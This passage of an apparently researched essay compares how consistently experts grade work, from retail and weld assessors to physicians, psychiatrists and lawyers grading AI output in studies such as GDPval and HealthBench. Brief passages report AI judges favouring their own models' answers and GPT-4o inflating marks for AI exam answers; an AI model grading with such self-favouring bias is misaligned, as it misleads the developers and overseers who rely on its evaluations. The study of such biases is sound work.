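The assessors may still have been able to recognise a competent shop worker. Perhaps none of the portfolios contained enough evidence, in which case the majority was right every time and the 15 dissents were occasional mistakes. If all the portfolios were weak, that would push kappa towards zero, as a narrow range of quality did for grant proposals. The assessors also could not ask candidates to fill gaps in the paperwork. Some wanted to put a portfolio in more than one category, because the candidate seemed competent but had not proved it.

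Much of the disagreement in such studies is about how much evidence is needed and what kind. Harth and van Rijn describe a later experiment by Greatorex with two invented portfolios, one designed to show just enough competence and the other to fall just short. Fifteen assessors judged one portfolio and 12 judged the other, and they disagreed most about witness statements. Assessors would probably agree more about ordinary portfolios, because these were designed to be borderline.

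### Electricians and hairdressers

Harth and Hemker report much higher agreement. They compared assessors' decisions with internal verifiers' decisions, using records from 324 portfolios of electricians and hairdressers. For electricians, verifiers disagreed with 3.9% of the 2,114 decisions they checked, and kappa was 0.76. Kappa fell to 0.61 if "agree with comments" did not count as agreement. For hairdressers, verifiers disagreed with only 7 of 3,549 decisions, and the kappas ranged from 0.95 to 1.

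These figures mostly show how rarely a verifier overruled an assessor. Verifiers recorded on a form whether they agreed with the assessor's decision, so they normally knew what it was. Harth and Hemker acknowledge that the two judgements were not necessarily independent and that this may have made kappa too high. They asked some centres to make the judgements separately, but did not report those results on their own. One of the two researchers also worked for City & Guilds, which awards the certificates.

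Other features of the data could bias the results in either direction. Electricians could add evidence to their portfolios after the assessor's decision, so some verifiers passed portfolios that were stronger than the ones the assessor had seen, which would make agreement look too low. The kappas for electricians are also approximate because they combine pass rates from different sets of records (about 7,500 decisions for assessors and 1,282 for verifiers).

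Assessors passed about 89% of the electricians' recorded criteria. Pass rates were high partly because candidates came forward only when they and their assessors thought they were ready, so the decision to pass someone was in a sense made before the formal assessment. Many centres recorded only what candidates had achieved. Harth and Hemker had to leave those centres out, because records without failures can't be used to check whether two assessors would fail the same candidate.

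The researchers also checked whether electricians who did well on one unit did well on others, and estimated a reliability above 0.95. But the same assessor often judged a candidate several times, and one who liked a candidate might be generous on every unit. The estimate also fell to between 0.65 and 0.76 when they counted missing units as not achieved and excluded candidates with no results at all. They preferred the higher figure because a candidate with a missing unit may not have had the chance to do that kind of job.

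### Weld inspectors

Finished welds are well suited to re-examination because they stay the same between inspections and an inspector can examine them without meeting the welder. *The Subjective Judgement of Weld Quality and its Effect on Production Cost* (2013), a conference paper, describes a test in which experienced auditors looked for defects in the same welded parts several times. They disagreed with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. In another test, staff from different departments of the company scored samples, and the scores covered the whole scale, from "good" to needing repair. Rejecting sound welds is expensive. For one sample that some staff approved, the potential saving was as much as 24%.

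The paper's summary gives no rate of agreement, but we can calculate one from a small experiment with trainees. In *Evaluating Student Capability to Inspect Welding Quality Using a GRRS Technique* (Smith, Drake and Bridwell, 2008), six welding students studied the American Welding Society's written definitions, then checked 12 welds for nine kinds of flaw, such as cracks and surface holes. A few days later they checked the same welds again, with new labels and in a different order.

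The students changed 22% of their answers on average, with individual students ranging from 8% to 31%. Smith and colleagues print one student's full answers, 30% of which changed between the two rounds, for a kappa of 0.39. They also print every student's first-round answers about undercut, a groove melted into the metal beside a weld. In those answers, pairs of students agreed on 76% of the welds, for a kappa of 0.50.

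Certified inspectors would probably do better than students partway through their first course. The instructors had also deliberately made many of the flaws marginal and had no answer key. But the auditors' results suggest that experience does not remove the problem. Smith and colleagues searched the welding literature and found no earlier method for testing whether inspectors' results were repeatable, although the industry relies heavily on visual inspection.

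### Do written standards help?

The evidence on trade assessors is thin. None of these studies tested people who certify plumbers, gas fitters, carpenters or roofers, and none had qualified tradespeople repeat their whole assessment with a new assessor. Murphy's research included bricklaying and vehicle maintenance, but the count of split units combines them with office and care work. *Validation of vocational qualifications* (2014) concludes that centres would have to standardise how and when they record results before anyone could properly estimate the reliability of their assessments.

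There is even less evidence about whether trade assessors would reach the same verdict twice. Wilmut and colleagues report that one school examiner's marks on two occasions agreed hardly better than the marks of two different examiners. If trade assessors are similar, much of the disagreement between them comes from each assessor's own inconsistency rather than from lasting differences in standards.

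A rough comparison with wine judging is still possible, because kappa for pass-or-fail verdicts equals the correlation when both assessors pass the same share of candidates. Two wine judges' scores correlate at 0.34 on average. If their scores follow a bell curve and each judge passes the half of the wines they scored higher, their kappa would be about 0.22. Swedish driving examiners agreed much better, with a kappa of at least 0.61 for any pass rate between 10% and 90%. Assessors of retail portfolios agreed no better than the wine judges, with a kappa around zero.

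Both groups had written standards, so the standards alone can't explain the difference. Driving examiners watched the same events and looked for specific faults, while the retail assessors had to judge whether a file of paperwork was sufficient evidence. *Two heads are better than one*, a 2002 paper by Greatorex, cites Wolf's argument that writing a standard down does not make it secure. Assessors also need a shared understanding, which they get from working together. The driving examiners may have had more of this shared understanding, and their candidates probably varied more in ability than the retail portfolios varied in quality.

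Assessors also seem to agree more when every candidate does the same task. In a 1974 comparison that Wilmut and colleagues cite, the reliability between assessors was 0.92 for history exam scripts but 0.61 for history coursework. In an exam, everyone answers questions from the same paper, whereas coursework differs from one pupil to the next. A legal memo is closer to coursework or a portfolio than to a driving test. A checklist might help two lawyers agree on whether each citation is real, but they could still disagree about whether the memo supports its conclusion well enough.

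## Grading studies: how far professionals agree about AI work

Since 2024, AI developers and academics have paid professionals to grade large amounts of AI-written work, often with two or more people grading the same piece. Agreement between these graders has varied as widely as it does among trade assessors, from barely better than chance to almost perfect. Much of the difference comes from what the graders had to decide.

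### GDPval

The broadest of these studies is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including nursing, accounting and software development. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced in response. For 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, other members of the same occupation compared the professional's work with AI systems' attempts, without labels to show which was which.

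Graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average. A grader who was new to a task spent 109 minutes, about a quarter of the time a professional needed to do the task.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. If graders recognised AI work and shared a prejudice against it, they would have agreed more closely without judging its quality any better.

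Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI system's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H1 and H2:

agreement = average of 1 − |H1 − H2|

Two graders score 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if one gives a win and the other a tie, and 0 if they give opposite verdicts. Agreement between human graders averaged 70.8%. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time.

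Three people graded each AI deliverable. If ties were rare, 70.8% agreement between pairs of graders means that all three agreed on about 56% of the deliverables and split two to one on about 44%. If each grader had decided by coin toss, all three would have agreed about 25% of the time.

### Correcting GDPval for chance

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report kappa, which they consider less suitable for scores with three ordered levels. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered levels, and their formula is the same as its measure of observed agreement. Only the chance level is missing. If graders choose wins, ties and losses at random with probabilities *w*, *t* and *l*, it is:

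chance agreement = 1 − 2*wl* − *t*(1 − *t*)

With no ties and equal numbers of wins and losses, the agreement expected by chance is 50%. If 10% of the verdicts are ties, it rises only to 50.5%. Using the 50% figure, chance-corrected agreement is (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42 for the human graders and 0.31 for the automated grader.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a later study, found a similar level of agreement. Pairs of annotators who chose between two AI answers agreed 72.1% of the time, with a reported kappa of 0.42.

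However, only the strongest model in GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, had nearly equal numbers of wins and losses. It won or tied 47.6% of the time. The table shows the chance level for OpenAI's models, ignoring ties.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |

Including Claude at 50%, the chance level for the five models averages 59%. If the 70.8% agreement applied to these five alone, kappa would be about 0.3. So 0.4 is probably a little high, and 0.3 to 0.4 is a safer estimate. The two NeurIPS committees agreed about as well, with kappas of 0.33 and 0.34.

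Graders can also agree more easily when choosing between two pieces of work than when passing or failing one, because choosing removes level noise, the variation in how harsh graders are overall. A harsh grader will be harsh about both pieces, so the harshness doesn't affect which one they choose. Level noise remains when a company asks its lawyers whether a single memo is good enough.

### Why graders agreed less about stronger models

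Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could more easily tell these models' work from a professional's and were less likely to prefer it. Any competent grader will notice when an AI system leaves out half of what the client asked for, but when both pieces of work are good, the choice may depend on whether the grader cares more about layout or calculations.

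Some of the difference, though, arises because chance agreement is much higher for weak models. Raw agreement would therefore fall as models approached the professionals' standard, even if graders stayed equally good at telling good work from bad.

In a follow-up, other experts looked at work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's. They judged GPT-5's work better 23% of the time. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker, and they rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. We would expect a figure close to 23% given how often graders disagree. If two graders disagree on 29.2% of deliverables and each prefers GPT-5's work 39% of the time, the second will reverse 24% of the losses the first gave GPT-5 and 37% of the wins.

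This noise matters less for GDPval's main purpose, comparing models, because each model's win rate averages over hundreds of comparisons. Averaging does not remove all of its effect, however. Graders who chose at random would give every model a win rate of 50%, so noise moves win rates toward 50% and makes weak models look closer to professionals than they are.

### Physicians grading health answers

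In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians have the narrower task of deciding whether an AI system's answer to a health query meets a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, and nearly all the cases had exactly two graders.

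The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would agree 65% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²), and kappa is about 0.37. When one physician failed an answer on a criterion, a second physician would have passed it about half the time.

Differences in physicians' overall leniency, or level noise, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, compared with 15.8% for differences between the criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

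Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise. This is too high because their model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers. Pairs of physicians who graded the same answer provide a better estimate. Dividing half of their disagreement rate by the total variance of 0.18 shows that noise of all kinds makes up roughly 60% of the variation. That leaves about 20% for real differences between answers judged on the same criterion.

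Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency.

Physicians disagreed more when the query was ambiguous or left out important facts. Physicians had labelled the queries in advance, in a separate group decision. The graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where better information could have removed some uncertainty, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that nobody knows the right answer. This suggests that physicians filled the gaps differently, perhaps with one imagining an elderly patient and another a healthy adult. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would probably remove only a small part of it.

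Ratings of overall quality on a scale have produced mixed results. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated diabetes advice from a chatbot and from other clinicians. The ICC was 0.27 for a single rater and 0.53 for the average of three. They agreed least about clinical accuracy, with an ICC of 0.09, though this could be because nearly all the advice was accurate. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), psychiatrists rated chatbots' replies about mental health, and the ICC was below 0.40 on every factor.

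Agreement was higher among audiologists. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared an AI system's handling of simulated cases with that of human audiologists, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.57. All four scored the AI system higher on average. Raters whose individual scores are fairly noisy can still agree on which group did better if the gap is large and there are enough cases.

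### Almost perfect agreement on literal questions

The highest figures come from studies that break the work into many small requirements. *MKA* (2026) applies GDPval's agreement formula to pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria in professional tasks. Human raters agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% in GDPval, and kappa was 0.996. All three raters gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the criteria. Agreement this high is rare even for simple checks, so it would be worth testing whether another group of raters could match it.

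Two other studies found high but less extreme agreement:

- In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten annotators with PhD-level training checked whether AI-written research reports contained specific pieces of knowledge. They made 3,695 checks, though on only 12 reports, with a kappa of 0.84.
- In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked AI systems' legal reasoning against a detailed breakdown of the issues in each case. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.87.

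HealthBench's physicians also judged one criterion at a time, but their kappa was only 0.37, probably because their criteria were of a different kind. The annotators for *DRBench Pro* were told to look only for what the report stated and not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. AI models used by Borgohain and Mariathas classified most of HealthBench's criteria as calling for a value judgement. Two physicians can agree on what an answer says and still disagree about whether it is cautious enough.

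Scientists had a similar problem when they judged peer reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). The reviews covered papers from the Nature family of journals, and some were written by people and others by AI systems. Pairs of scientists judged whether 908 individual points from the reviews were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of the points, but kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that the scientists called about 89% of the points correct, and that when one called a point incorrect, the other disagreed about 64% of the time.

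Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that depends less on how common each verdict is, was 0.82 for the same data. But as with the lawyers' memos, kappa is more useful when experts are meant to catch mistakes. The scientists agreed more about the AI systems' points (kappa 0.47) than about the human reviewers' (0.12), perhaps because the AI systems' mistakes were more obvious.

High agreement among graders using the same list of requirements also doesn't show that the list is the right one. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators each wrote their own marking criteria for questions about business cases, with an average of 10.7 criteria per question. Two annotators' lists typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. For one case, their scores for the same AI answer ranged from 0% to 100%. If the researchers had given everyone a single list, the scores would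 probably have been much closer, but the annotators would still have disagreed about what makes a good answer.

Two lawyers reviewing the company's legal memo could therefore agree on every checklist item and both miss the misread termination clause because nobody had put it on the list.

### Researchers rating research ideas

Experts have more difficulty predicting how something will turn out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers reviewed proposals for projects on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI system's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human experts' ideas 4.8.

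The researchers measured agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12 if the scores followed bell curves and the second half only had to put each idea on the correct side of the middle.

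The same study gives figures of 66.0% for NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR in 2024, but these aren't fully comparable with its figure for ideas. The NeurIPS figure appears to be an average of the rates for accepted and rejected papers, since the second committee upheld 49% of acceptances and 85% of rejections, which average 67%. It includes all the borderline papers, which the test of ideas left out. On the other hand, each idea had only two to four reviewers, so half of the reviewers was just one or two people, while a NeurIPS committee had at least three reviewers and a chair. Ideas are plausibly harder to judge than finished papers, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

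To test the ideas, the same group then had researchers carry out 43 of them, assigned at random (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the experiments | 4.8 | 6.0 |
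| Effectiveness, after the experiments | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall score, before | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall score, after | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on every measure. After the experiments they scored lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could have been due to chance.

The first reviewers' scores seem to have been biased as well as very noisy, since they overrated the AI system's ideas on average. Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers often assumed an idea would work, while the later reviewers could see whether it had. The later reviewers also noticed problems such as missing comparisons with existing methods.

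There are other possible explanations. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with cheaper automatic evaluation. But leaving out these six did not change the conclusions, and reviewers thought both groups of projects had followed the original ideas about equally well.

In most cases, scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores given after them. The first scores may still have been of some use, because the later scores are expert opinions too, and noise in both sets would make any real relationship look weaker.

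These AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting results is less likely to have changed.

### When the original authors are the only judges

Specialists who have worked on a question for months should be able to judge an AI system's answer better than an ordinary reviewer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and one or more of the original authors then reviewed it.

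Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. One agent tried a few signals for detecting a change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

Each paper has only one set of scores, so we can't calculate agreement between experts. The reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, but that doesn't show that their scores are reliable. The handwriting examiners in an earlier section often called a comparison easy when they got it wrong.

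The two rejections alone are weak evidence. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, and a reviewer who rejected papers at random at that rate would reject both 56% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

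The verdict is also more convincing because the scores were well below the level for acceptance and many of the criticisms are specific enough for another expert to check. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, so they would have been rejected whatever a reviewer thought of the research. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same problems but were more lenient. The agents' own reviews mostly gave a "weak reject", but one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its review too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues note that, because neither paper was good, they can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

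The authors' verdict is good evidence that these two papers had serious flaws. It can't show how often other experts would agree, or whether the authors would have accepted a good answer that took a different approach from their own. One way to find out would be to have other specialists grade the agent's paper and the original without being told which is which.

### Automated graders compared with experts

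Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI systems to grade other AI systems. They usually test an automated grader by checking whether it agrees with experts as often as experts agree with each other.

HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, passes this test. It agrees with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. Macro-F1 measures how well two sets of verdicts match, counting "met" and "not met" equally even though one is much more common. A second physician would score about 0.68, estimated from the physicians' pass rate and disagreement rate.

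An AI grader can agree with experts more than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), three experts checked whether answers stated particular claims. Agreement (kappa) was 0.48 between two experts, but 0.59 and 0.55 between an expert and two AI judges. By the square-root rule, which should hold approximately here, a judge with no noise or bias would reach about 0.69 (√0.48) with each expert, which is higher than either AI judge scored.

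According to the study, a popular test of whether an AI judge can replace an expert gets easier to pass the more the experts disagree. A developer could therefore improve an AI judge's result by hiring experts who agree less.

*BenGER* (2026) compared AI judges with blind human reviewers on answers to German legal problems. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' averages, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. But when the study compared GPT-5.4-mini with the expert who had created the problems, the model passed the replacement test on answers by people and failed it on answers by AI systems. The study used only one such expert, who was not blind, so this could be a quirk of that expert's marking. If this is typical, AI judges are weakest at grading AI answers, which are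 the work developers most want them to check.

AI judges may also have biases that experts don't share. GDPval's automated grader agreed less well with experts about capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI systems' answers to a Polish legal exam much higher marks than the official examining committee did. It praised their logic and use of legal provisions, and largely overlooked weaknesses the committee had pointed out.

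Newer models may be better judges, but most of the tests are small. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons from GDPval tasks, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%, so the result does not show that the model is better than GDPval's own grader, which agreed 65.7% of the time. In the study of research ideas, the best AI grader scored 53.3% and the human reviewers 56.1%. The AI graders' percentages suggest that the test used 60 ideas. If so, the gap is less than two ideas.

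Splitting grading into parts seems to affect human and AI judges differently. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts' agreement about correctness improved by 11% when they scored each point in an answer separately instead of rating the whole answer on a five-point scale. But *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that AI graders came closest to experts' scores when they used a single scoring guide, and did worse when the researchers split it into separate criteria. The two studies measured different things, though, and the legal experts could have agreed more without scoring more accurately.

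### The figures side by side

The values marked "yes" in the table are corrected for chance and describe individual graders, so they are roughly comparable, though they still depend on how much the work varied in quality. The values for GDPval and HealthBench were calculated from the published percentages.

| Domain | Task | Experts | Statistic | Value | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Choose between AI and professional work | 3 per deliverable | Weighted kappa | 0.3 to 0.4 | Yes |
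| Health answers (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Decide whether an answer meets a criterion | 186 | Kappa | 0.37 | Yes |
| Diabetes advice (*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*) | Rate overall quality | 3 per average | ICC, one rater | 0.27 | Yes |
| Audiology (*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*) | Rate the handling of a case | 4 | ICC, one rater | 0.57 | Yes |
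| Peer review (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*) | Decide whether a criticism is correct | 2 per point | Kappa | 0.28 | Yes |
| Science answers (*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*) | Decide whether an answer states a claim | 3 | Kappa | 0.48 | Yes |
| Research reports (*DRBench Pro*) | Check for required knowledge | 10 | Kappa | 0.84 | Yes |
| Legal reasoning (*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*) | Check each legal issue | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 | Yes |
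| Professional tasks (*MKA*) | Pass or fail single criteria | 3 | Kappa | 0.996 | Yes |
| German law (*BenGER*) | Score a whole answer | Several per answer | ICC, panel average | 0.84 | No: a single reviewer's value would be lower |
| Research ideas (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) | Rate a proposal | 79 | Agreement on the top and bottom quarters | 56.1% | No: chance is 50%, and the middle half is missing |
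| AI research (Kirgis and colleagues) | Review a paper | One set of scores per paper | None | None | No: no second verdict |

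## Interviews and questionnaires: is expert disagreement error or a difference in standards?

Studies such as GDPval show how often professionals disagree about AI work, but not why. If one lawyer gives a memo 8 out of 10 and another gives it 4, the first may have overlooked a clause. Or both may have read it carefully but disagree about whether a memo should commit to an answer or spell out every risk.

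The usual response to expert disagreement is to treat it as noise and average it away. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues against this because several answers can be plausible and the variation between people's labels contains information worth keeping. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Researchers who study practical exams for health professions have a similar dispute. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* describes a view of assessors as "information processors" whom training can make more consistent, but it found that assessors approached the task from different perspectives.

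This dispute is partly about what an organisation wants, since noise is by definition unwanted variation, but it is also partly factual. Experts who disagree because they have different standards should be able to explain those standards and should apply them the same way next time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues tested the first of these in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, the study of psychiatrists in the previous section. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists practised on examples and discussed their differences in a 90-minute calibration session. Each then rated every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which system had written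 it.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
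| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are poor by the usual rule of thumb. The study's pooled ICC of 0.269 overstates agreement. It is higher than the average of the eight separate values (0.21) because it counts differences between factors as if they were differences between replies.

The low values don't mean that the psychiatrists were scoring at random. A narrow range of quality lowers an ICC, and few of the replies seem to have been dangerous, since even the strictest psychiatrist's harm scores averaged almost 4. The ICC used here also counts differences in harshness as disagreement, and those differences were large on some factors.

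Disagreement was among the highest on the most dangerous topics. For replies to suicidal users, the three scores differed from their mean by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Disagreement was about as high for replies about hallucinations as for those about suicide. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, although these topics made up a fifth of all replies.

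### What the psychiatrists said

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three outlooks:

- A put safety first and began by asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided harm usually passed, even if it offered limited help.
- B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. A reply could be safe but so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again.
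- C emphasised culture and context. Since a chatbot can't know how isolated its user is or whom they could turn to, C wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

The interviews account well for the scores on boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 and told the interviewer that a high grade required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

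Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was a conflict of values rather than confusion about the scoring guide. But the guide was unclear. It reserved a 4 for replies with a "clear role statement" that also recommended professional care when needed, which supports C. It described a 2 as a reply that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply with no disclaimer that did not overstep fitted neither description, so the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves how to score it. Clearer wording might have removed some of the disagreement without changing anyone's values.

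The interviews explain the harm scores less well, partly because the study describes the harm scale in two contradictory ways. In the results section, higher scores mean more harm, and C is described as finding the replies both the most harmful and the least adequate. But in the scoring guide, which the psychiatrists saw beside every reply, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The guide is more credible, because under the other reading C would have considered harm highly likely for almost every reply. So C saw the least harm and B the most.

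C was therefore strict about disclaimers and empathy but lenient about harm. That could still be a coherent outlook, since a reply can be harmless but inadequate. But nobody would have predicted from the interviews that B, rather than the safety-minded A, would give the worst harm scores. The interviewers asked the psychiatrists why their ratings differed, and people can usually find a reason for scores they have already given. Asking them to state their standards before they saw any replies would have been a better test, and Jafari and colleagues recommend doing this in future.

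### Why three raters are too few

The study has many replies but only three psychiatrists, each with a different outlook. It therefore can't separate the effect of psychiatrist C's outlook from the effects of C's training, personality or interpretation of the guide.

The largest gap also depends on one person. On boundaries, A's and C's averages were 1.69 points apart, but A's and B's were only 0.28 apart. If someone like B had taken part instead of C, the most striking result would have disappeared. With two more people like C, A would have looked like the outlier. The reported margin of error for the pooled ICC (0.245 to 0.293) is narrow because there were so many ratings, and we can infer little from it about what three other psychiatrists would have done.

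HealthBench used many more physicians, so it gives a better idea of how common such gaps are, although its physicians judged different questions. Their general leniency made little difference to the verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician being strict about some criteria and lenient about others, as C was, these differences seem to have accounted for about 8% of the variation in verdicts.

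Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with more experts. That seems right, because the result shows that trained psychiatrists can disagree this much after a calibration session, but not that they usually do.

### When a rule settles the question

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. They think it might only have produced conformity, and that agreeing on a score would have required someone to give up their clinical philosophy. But experts can apply a rule they would not have chosen, as judges do with laws they dislike.

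Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, gave clinicians such a rule. Six clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Most of the simulated users showed some risk of suicide. The scoring guide settled the question that had divided A and C by classing a chatbot's failure to disclose that it was an AI as "suboptimal" but low in potential for harm. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists' pooled ratings.

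The guide probably doesn't fully explain the high agreement. The conversations varied widely in quality, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful one, which makes agreement easier. The clinicians also received feedback after every 30 conversations, and all of them worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Still, in 27.5% of disagreements between two clinicians, one had chosen the best category and the other the most harmful.

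Psychiatrists can also agree closely when the question is narrower, such as how much danger the writer of an online post is in, rather than what a good reply would be. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a four-level guide to rate the suicide risk of people who had written online posts. Weighted kappa was 0.94 to 0.96, though on only 20 posts.

C would presumably still think Spring Health's guide is too forgiving about disclosure. But with the rule, the argument is about one decision that people can see and challenge, rather than hundreds of separate ratings.

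### Do experts apply their own standards consistently?

The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so we can't tell whether they would have given the same scores again. Two other studies come closer to answering this. In both, experts scored AI-written business proposals, each suggesting a product based on a patent, on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 proposals in three technical fields. After correction for chance, agreement between experts was often close to zero, although it reached 0.48 for market size among the experts in language technology. Experts agreed more about which proposals belonged in the upper half, which the researchers took as a sign of shared structure. However, two experts who each picked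 half the proposals at random would have an overlap of about 0.33 (the number of proposals both picked, divided by the number at least one picked). Some of the reported overlaps were little or no higher, at 0.33, 0.42 and 0.43.

The researchers then had AI judges predict each expert's scores. A personalised judge saw up to nine examples of that expert's scores for other proposals, while an aggregate judge saw examples from other experts. If all disagreement came from momentary mistakes, an expert's own past scores would be no more useful for prediction than another expert's.

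With nine examples, the personalised judge's upper half of the proposals matched the expert's better than the aggregate judge's did on five of the six qualities. For technical validity, the overlap was 0.71 for the personalised judge and 0.59 for the aggregate judge. The exception was innovativeness, where the personalised judge did slightly worse (0.72 compared with 0.76). A constant difference in harshness can't explain these results, because each expert's upper half depends only on how that expert ordered the proposals. At least some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from lasting differences in what experts value.

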